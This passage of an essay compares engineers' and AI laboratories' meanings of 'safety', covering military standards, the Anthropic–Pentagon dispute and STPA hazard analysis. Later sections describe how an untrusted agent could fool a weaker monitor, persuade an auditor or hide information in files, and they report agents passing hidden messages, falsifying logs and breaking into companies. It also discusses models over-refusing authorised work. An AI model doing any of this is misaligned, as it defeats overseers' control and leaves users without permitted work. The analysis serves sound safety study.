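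These definitions come from the 2012 text. The current version is dated 27 September 2023, according to the page *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* on AcqNotes, a guide to military purchasing. Military engineers have begun adapting their methods to AI. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes work on this at the safety office of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command, which has to get new capabilities to soldiers quickly and with limited resources.

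### Verification and validation

Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers must verify that each safeguard is in place and validate that it is effective. More generally, verification means checking whether a system meets its written requirements, and validation means checking whether it does what people need in the conditions where they will use it.

Suppose an AI system draws up a list of targets, and an officer must approve each one. Engineers can verify this safeguard by trying to send an unapproved target to a weapon and checking that the software blocks it. To validate it, they could slip 200 wrong targets into an exercise with realistic conditions and time pressure, and count how many the officers reject. If the officers approve 20 of them, the safeguard fails for one in ten wrong targets, even though the software asked for approval every time.

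Validation applies to a particular task. A language model that summarises maintenance reports well may be poor at deciding which building is a command post. One company official's chief worry was reportedly that nobody had validated the model for drawing up target lists.

### Red lines

The companies' promises to the military have mostly concerned what the military may use a model for. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit described below, describes Anthropic's approach. The company trained Claude to follow human values and intentions, added software to detect harmful use of the commercial version, and made customers agree to a usage policy. The military used a version called Claude Gov, which had a looser policy. That policy allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but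 prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic calls these two prohibitions its red lines.

A red line does not show how often the model makes mistakes in the jobs it is allowed to do. If an officer approved a strike on the wrong building because Claude had misread a report, the strike would cross neither line.

The policy was also only a contract: Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the military used the model. MIL-STD-882E ranks types of safeguards by how effective they usually are, with designs that remove the hazard first and a group made up of signs, procedures, training and protective equipment last. A usage policy would at best belong in that last group, which the standard advises against relying on alone when a mishap could kill someone.

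### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two red lines. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Press reports from that period quoted him as saying the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

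Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to an account the government has not disputed, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and did not say that its models were unsafe. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might invoke a law that treats a company as essential to national security and forces it to supply its product.

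Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label, which he formally applied on 3 March. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's terms of service would never outweigh "the safety, the readiness, or the lives of American troops". He used "safety" to mean protecting soldiers, which is also a stated aim of MIL-STD-882E.

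One of the department's complaints would make sense to a safety engineer. Emil Michael, who led its negotiations with Anthropic, said the company's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. An air defence crew with two minutes to react could not wait for a supplier to answer a call. But the arrangement was an offer to relax the red lines in special cases, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other role in military decisions.

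### Whether Anthropic's objection was about safety in the engineers' sense

In his statement of 26 February, Amodei said that current AI could not yet do certain jobs "safely and reliably". Anthropic had said the same of lethal autonomous warfare in its emails to the department, given how grave a mistake could be. The company based this judgement on its training and testing of Claude and on what it knew of the model's failure modes.

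This claim is much closer to the engineers' usage than a refusal rate is, because it concerns a particular use, how the model might fail there, and the loss that could result. A safety engineer would still find it incomplete. The court's summary of the emails includes no error rate or level of reliability at which Anthropic would change its mind. Without those, the department could not have tested the claim.

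Anthropic's objection to surveillance is only partly about malfunction. The company warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a kind of malfunction. But it also opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), and a model that carried out such surveillance perfectly would make the violation worse. This second objection concerns safety only if "safety" covers every harm from AI.

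Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. That suggests the company meant what it said, though critics of the industry may suspect that it took its stand for publicity. The loss isn't evidence that Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons, or that it is reliable enough for the military work that Anthropic allowed.

### OpenAI's agreement and the contract papers

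On 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out, OpenAI reportedly completed its own agreement to put models on classified military networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed on with the department was "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI was a rival and Anthropic had just lost its place.

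In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained through a lawsuit. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright. Each of the four contracts from July 2025 was worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses that included warfighting and intelligence, and to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February lets the company's engineers work alongside military units, including combatant commands.

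Two of the documents indicate that the department asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model would refuse military requests. The department and OpenAI both replied that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contained no such provision. The documents are therefore evidence only of a proposal.

Even if the wording had survived, it would not have made the model less safe for every job. A medic who needs the dose of a nerve agent antidote is in danger if the model refuses, but when a planner asks for a list of targets, answering may be more dangerous than refusing, for the planner or for others.

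OpenAI's spokesman told The Intercept that the signed agreement prohibits using the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for making high-stakes automated decisions. He said the tools refuse uses that cross these lines, which would mean the limits are enforced by the technology as well as by contract. Outsiders can't check how well this works. The amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it before releasing the document.

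Under the 2025 contracts, the companies also provide the department with "risk forecasting" exercises about dangers from their own future models. Khlaaf told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessments would serve the public better. But manufacturers routinely analyse their own products' hazards, and MIL-STD-882E requires contractors to take part. To protect the buyer, the government can see the contractor's record of hazards, and an official outside the company accepts the risk. Her objection is strongest if the department has nobody who can check what the laboratories tell it.

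### What the courts have decided

Anthropic challenged the supply chain label in two courts, because Hegseth had applied it under two laws. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the label under the first law, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it.

The government's technical case had largely collapsed by then. In a four-page memorandum, Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, or that the model might "drift" as the company fed it new data. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that a model does not change once the military has installed it and that the company cannot alter it or shut it down. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued instead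 that it could not trust Anthropic.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the second law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He also cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

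Katsas was treating the laboratories' main safety measure as a hazard, and some evidence supports this view. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the court in San Francisco saw no sign that anyone had introduced the limits maliciously. Engineers would address such a hazard by testing the model on the military's own tasks and making sure that people could keep working without it. The department and its cloud suppliers already test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations.

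At a hearing in May, Katsas had called the model "unpredictable" and his colleague Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions apply equally to the models the department buys from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so they are better reasons for caution about using any language model in combat than for excluding one supplier.

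The September ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. The outcome of neither case depended on whether Claude was accurate enough for any particular military job.

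### "Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain"

The AI Now Institute and Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, addressed that question in an August 2026 visual report, *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that the military uses several AI programs in a row, each with its own flaws. One program might recognise vehicles in drone footage, another might translate intercepted calls, and a language model might combine the results into a recommendation.

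Errors can build up along such a chain. If a recommendation is right only when all *n* steps are right, and each step is right with probability *p* independently of the others, the chance that the recommendation is right is

*pⁿ*.

Four steps that are each 90% accurate give a correct recommendation 66% of the time, and four that are each 60% accurate do so 13% of the time. Real chains can be more accurate than this, because a later step may expose an earlier mistake. They can also be less accurate than their designers expect, if several programs rely on the same out-of-date map and appear to confirm one another.

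Khlaaf cited an Associated Press investigation of the Israeli military, which used a language model to translate intercepted Arabic. The model mistranslated a word for "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list. Someone noticed the mistake. The case shows that such errors happen, but not how often or how many go unnoticed.

She also said that the systems' basic accuracy and reliability is "30 to 60%", which she thought was not really different from indiscriminate targeting. She didn't name a source in the interview. The two ends of her range match figures Bloomberg published in February 2024 for Project Maven, the American military's AI targeting programme. Soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, while Maven's software did so about 60% of the time, or about 30% in snow. If those are the figures she meant, they are more than two years old and describe image recognition,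 so they can't be used to estimate how often a current language model picks the wrong target.

If a program recognises tanks with 60% accuracy, the share of strikes that would hit something else need not be 40%, because it also depends on how often the program mistakes other vehicles for tanks. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 vehicles in an area are tanks. A program that finds 60 of the tanks and mistakes 2% of the other 900 vehicles for tanks will flag 78 vehicles, of which 18, or 23%, are not tanks. If it mistakes only 0.1% of the others, fewer than 2% of its flags will be wrong. The program misses 40 tanks in both cases, but the danger to civilians is very different. Judging whether a targeting system is indiscriminate requires knowing what share of its proposed targets are wrong, and neither Khlaaf nor the military's commanders have given that figure for a language model.

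### Whether a human decision is enough

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the American command responsible for the Middle East, says that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He says AI only helps them sort through data, doing in seconds what used to take hours or days. Retired officers make a similar argument. David Deptula, a former air force general, told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Joseph Votel, a retired army general, favours using AI to help select targets because it can search far more data than people can.

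Khlaaf thinks this distinction is superficial in practice, because people under pressure tend to approve whatever the computer recommends. Her argument also applies to Anthropic's red line. If Claude is too unreliable to choose targets alone, it is still unreliable when an officer approves its choices, so safety depends on how well the officer checks them. She probably goes too far, since an officer with time and a separate source of information can reject a bad target, which no one can do with a fully autonomous weapon. But an officer who sees only the model's own summary has no separate source to check it against, like the second model that read the same midnight copy of the patient's record.

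The main difficulty is the time available for each decision. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* describes an objective of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 50 officers shared the work equally, each would have three minutes per decision. Five officers would have 18 seconds each. Nobody can tell whether Cooper's assurance describes a real safeguard without knowing how many people take part and what they check. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, finds that the degree of human oversight in the American war with Iran in 2026 remains unclear.

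MIL-STD-882E treats human approval as a weaker safeguard than Cooper does. Under the standard, procedures and training can make a mishap less likely, but they cannot move a hazard into the "eliminated" category. Software that blocks unapproved targets is a stronger safeguard than a rule requiring approval, but it can only guarantee that someone pressed the approval button.

### The school in Minab

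An airstrike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab at the start of the war. The Intercept describes it as an American strike that killed 120 schoolchildren, while Khlaaf refers to 160 civilian casualties. The two figures may not cover the same people.

Nobody has established publicly whether AI played any part. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that American forces had used Claude in the bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification", and Khlaaf says the department has confirmed using it for targeting through Maven. Neither claim shows that Claude was used in this strike. Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether Anthropic's tools had been involved, and Khlaaf says the cause is still unclear.

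The American military may not be able to find out whether a strike that killed a civilian used AI. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An American official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. When Airwars and The Independent investigated, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. Under MIL-STD-882E, reports of mishaps are supposed to show whether a known hazard is more dangerous than engineers thought. If nobody records which strikes involved AI, nobody can use deaths like al-Rawi's to correct estimates of how safe it is.

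## Whether the two meanings can be reconciled

Officers, hospital managers and regulators would make fewer mistakes if "safe" meant the same to them as to the companies they deal with. Engineers could include the laboratories' concerns in their definition, or the two sides could use different words. If they do neither, anyone who calls something safe could state what they mean.

### One definition for both

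Habli's definition, freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, is broad enough to cover most of what the laboratories test for. Under this definition, misuse and misalignment are causes that can put a larger system into a hazardous state. For example, a model that hides its mistakes matters because a doctor who trusts it may order the wrong dose. Some of the vocabulary already matches. Feakins and colleagues think that what alignment researchers call a "threat model" is roughly what ISO/IEC Guide 51 calls a hazardous event.

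STPA is Leveson's method of tracing losses back to unsafe commands. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted it to AI systems in *From Silos to Systems*. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) then tried STPA on a scenario from an existing sketch of a safety case. In the scenario, an AI company lets an agent write code and run experiments for its researchers, without knowing whether it can trust the agent. The agent can reach the web and the company's valuable code, so it might send the code to outsiders. A weaker but trusted model checks the agent's work, a human auditor inspects anything suspicious, and a team of developers can shut the agent down.

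Mylius treated the whole company as the system. He listed six losses, chose the theft of intellectual property, and asked how each command in the company could help cause it. He traced four unsafe commands to possible causes. Managers under competitive pressure might delay a shutdown, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them. The software that wipes the agent's memory between tasks might fail without anyone noticing. The agent might talk the auditor into approving suspicious work, or keep information in files it is allowed to edit.

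No test of the model alone would reveal that the security staff lack authority. The point about files also looks prescient. Ten months later, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another in a shared software store and went on to break into Hugging Face. The earlier point was about one agent preserving its memory, while this incident involved separate agents communicating, but a company that had asked Mylius's question might have watched the store more closely.

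The study is weaker evidence that STPA finds more than other methods do. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, as Mylius acknowledges, so it is unsurprising that he found causes it had left out. A fair comparison would need two teams to analyse the same system separately. He examined one hazard out of 18, in an imagined company, and estimated no probabilities. All six losses were the company's own, such as lost productivity or damage to its reputation, though he says a full analysis might add losses to other people.

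Mylius recommends that a laboratory assign one or two people to try the method on a single threat, compare the results with its existing analysis and record the resources used. He cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in its online services. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That suggests laboratories could spare the staff for a trial, but Google's trial didn't test the method on an AI system that might try to deceive its auditors.

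In a 2026 essay on Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, a former risk modeller at Britain's AI Security Institute points out that AI agents can act on the people and software that are supposed to control them. They could falsify logs, for example, or influence a regulator. STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method, can show where this might happen, but it cannot produce a model that won't try to do it. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use the method to find ways that people could lose control of AI, and say that their work does not address alignment. The engineers' definition can therefore include misalignment as a cause of hazards, but alignment researchers would still have to remove that cause.

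### When OpenAI used the engineers' method

OpenAI has worked this way before. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) describe a hazard analysis they carried out at the company on Codex, a model that wrote computer code.

They started with four losses: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discrimination, and serious errors that people make because of false information. Direct harm ranged from injury to the erosion of democracy. Together, the four losses are almost as broad as Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety, but they form a list that a reader can check.

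They then graded each hazard from 1 to 4 for severity and from A to E for likelihood. Alignment was one source of hazards, along with others such as security and system design. In one example, a programmer gives Codex code that contains a bug, and Codex adds more bugs. They graded this hazard 2B, meaning critical and probable, and their rules called for the company to stop operations and fix any problem with that grade immediately. With security tools, further training and clearer documentation, the grade fell to 2C, a risk that senior managers could accept or reject.

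Khlaaf and colleagues tested what Codex could do before they analysed its hazards. They admit that this may seem backwards, but nobody yet knew how such models failed. As a result, their hazard ratings depended on the model's limited abilities. They rated it improbable that Codex would help a hostile group build a weapons system because it could write only short programs to tight specifications, a reason that no longer holds for current models.

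The analysis shows that a laboratory could fit misuse, bias and misalignment into the engineers' format. It doesn't show that Codex became safer as a result. Most of the likelihoods were judgements, because there was little data. Codex had a fairly specific job, which made its hazards easier to list than those of a general-purpose chatbot.

### Separate words

A year later Khlaaf argued that alignment should not count as part of safety, which suggests using separate terms. "Safety" would mean freedom from unacceptable loss, and people would say "alignment", "security" or "content policy" for the rest. OpenAI, for instance, could call its "safe completion rate" a policy compliance rate without changing the test, and a hospital manager would be less likely to mistake the result for a promise about patient safety.

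Buyers and regulators would gain most from the change, and some alignment researchers would also welcome it. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* is by one who already avoids the word "safety". The laboratories would have to rename policies, tests and teams, and give up a word that helps them look responsible. Governments would need another title for the International AI Safety Report. Engineers would have to change very little, which helps explain why they like the idea more than the laboratories do.

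The choice of words can also affect who gets blamed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recalls the car industry's old slogan, "Engineering, Education, and Enforcement", which drew attention away from vehicle design. The paper warns against confusing safety with terms such as "responsible use". That phrase suggests that users should be careful, whereas "safety" leads people to ask what the manufacturer did.

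Yudkowsky has asked for different names for extinction and unfair bank loans, but the meanings of such names are hard to keep fixed. *Alignment and safety, part one*, by a former research director at the British institute, describes how earlier terms changed. Around 2015, people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety", in the author's view partly to gain legitimacy by including problems such as self-driving cars that crash. Some later had to say "existential safety" to recover their original meaning, and others switched to "alignment". A researcher recently told the author that they did alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff". The author thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

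Some cases also don't fit clearly under either "safety" or "security". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) proposes to separate the two terms as engineers do, by whether anyone intends the harm. That works badly for the models that broke into real companies during tests in 2026. The break-ins were accidents by that definition, because no person meant to harm the companies. But the defences that would have stopped them, such as isolated networks, are a security team's job. If a company divided the work strictly by intention, each team might leave this problem to the other.

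### Claims that name their terms

Fearnley and Habli ask people to state what they mean by safety. A stricter version of this request would require every safety claim to specify the loss it covers, the system and its use, the level of risk, and the evidence. Nobody would have to agree on a definition first, which is useful because specialists disagree even when they meet to discuss it. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) records definitions that ranged from a small drone not hitting the ceiling to "avoiding catastrophic failures".

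In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model "maintained high harmless response rates on single-turn harmful requests". A single-turn request is one message with no conversation before it. For one possible loss, death by poisoning, the claim might look like this with its terms filled in:

> When members of the public use Claude Opus 5 in [product] with [filters] switched on, its answers contribute to no more than [number] deaths by poisoning a year. [Body] has accepted this risk. The evidence is a test in which the model answered [number] of [number] requests from [source] harmfully, and [evidence] of how often such answers lead to a death.

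| Term | What Anthropic's sentence gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Requests that count as harmful | The injury or damage that could follow |
| System | The model | The product, its filters and its users |
| Use | Single messages | Who is asking, and for what purpose |
| Level of risk | "High" rates of harmless answers | A rate of harm, and who accepted it |
| Evidence | The existence of a test | How many requests, and how closely they resemble real ones |

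A summary has to leave things out, and some of these gaps would be easy to fill. The number of deaths would not be. It is roughly

malicious requests × share answered harmfully × share of those answers that cause an extra death.

Suppose people who mean harm send 10,000 requests a day, or 3.65 million a year, and the model gives harmful answers to 1% of them. That makes 36,500 harmful answers a year. If one in 100,000 of those answers causes a death that would not otherwise have happened, someone dies about every three years. If one in 1,000 does, about 36 people die each year. A refusal test measures only the 1%. Anthropic could estimate the number of malicious requests from its own records, but it would struggle to estimate the share of harmful answers that cause a death. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* argues that engineers first connect what people value to something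 measurable in the world and then estimate its probability, and it doubts that AI safety tests do both.

Laboratories can get closer to reconciling the two meanings than the July sentence does. In a September 2026 system card that covers Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that one kind of unwanted action occurred in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". From this rate, a reader can calculate that a million completions would contain fewer than 100 such actions, but the rate doesn't measure any losses they caused.

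A laboratory should not have to complete a safety claim alone. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* compares a model to a hard disk, which comes with a sheet of failure rates that engineers use to design a reliable system around it. On this approach, Anthropic would supply failure rates and the conditions in which it measured them, and the hospital would specify the losses to be prevented and the other safeguards. The comparison makes AI look more predictable than it is, because a model's failure rate can vary greatly with the questions people ask. The sheet would have to give separate rates for different kinds of work.

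A safety claim can also be explicit and still be alarming. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* defines an artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, as safe if deploying it carries no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. The essay takes this definition from Yudkowsky, who chose such a weak standard to stress how hard he thinks even that would be to meet. No engineer would accept that risk, but because the definition states both the loss and its probability, anyone can see what they would be accepting and object to it.

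### Engineers are changing their definition too

The engineers' meaning is not fixed either. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that driverless cars have exposed gaps in the definitions used by ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, including many in which the cars got in the way of its crews. When its software cannot handle a situation, a robotaxi may stop in the road to avoid a crash, as its designers intended, and block a fire engine. Nobody showed that any of these incidents injured anyone, but they put people at risk.

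Koopman and Widen propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints that stakeholders impose. These would usually include a limit on total risk. Other constraints could prevent a maker from reducing risk for some people at the expense of others. Suppose driverless cars cut road deaths in a country from 1,000 a year to 500, but deaths among pedestrians rose from 150 to 300. Total risk would have halved, but pedestrians would have good reason to call the cars unsafe. Koopman and Widen also extend "loss" to include harm to society, and recommend that engineers stop using "safe" on its own.

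Their most striking change drops the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case. A pilot can decide that the weather is too bad to fly, but a driverless car has to detect when it has left the conditions it was built for and respond acceptably. This brings the engineers' problem closer to the laboratories', since chatbot developers cannot assume a particular setting either. The problems still differ, because the car has only one job and its makers can list most of the kinds of people it might hit.

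The new definition has some of the faults of the all-harms view. "Harm to society" could mean almost anything, and someone has to decide whose constraints count. Koopman and Widen call the definition the start of a discussion. They give a good reason for changing the text instead of asking people to interpret the old one generously: companies that mainly want to comply will choose whichever reading costs them least. AI developers would do the same with a rule that they must "explain what they mean by safety", unless it specified what the explanation had to contain.

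### What better wording leaves unsolved

A hospital can state what it will use a model for, but the model's developer cannot list every use. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) suggests requiring that safeguards always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities, a constraint that does not depend on a complete list of uses. If the capabilities exceed the safeguards, the company must strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model can do. This is sensible, but a company can apply it only if it knows what its model can do, and users keep finding abilities that testers missed.

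Attackers can make an accurate claim false, as the saboteur could at the chemical reactor. If someone publishes a jailbreak that works every time, an accurate figure of 1% for harmful answers is immediately out of date. A claim about misuse therefore needs a date and a commitment to withdraw it when the attacks change.

For some harms, nobody has agreed on a limit to write into the claim. In their study of loss of control, Barrett and colleagues report that some researchers count losing control of an AI as a harm in itself, but more treat it as a hazard that may lead to harm. An engineer who treats it as a hazard could derive a limit from a tolerable number of deaths. If it is a harm in itself, someone would have to decide how much control people may give up even if nobody dies. Habli wants the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, to take part in decisions about acceptable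 risk, and *Unsafe at any AUC* calls for democratic discussion of the definitions themselves. Neither proposes a figure, so a developer that wanted one in its claim today would have to choose it alone.
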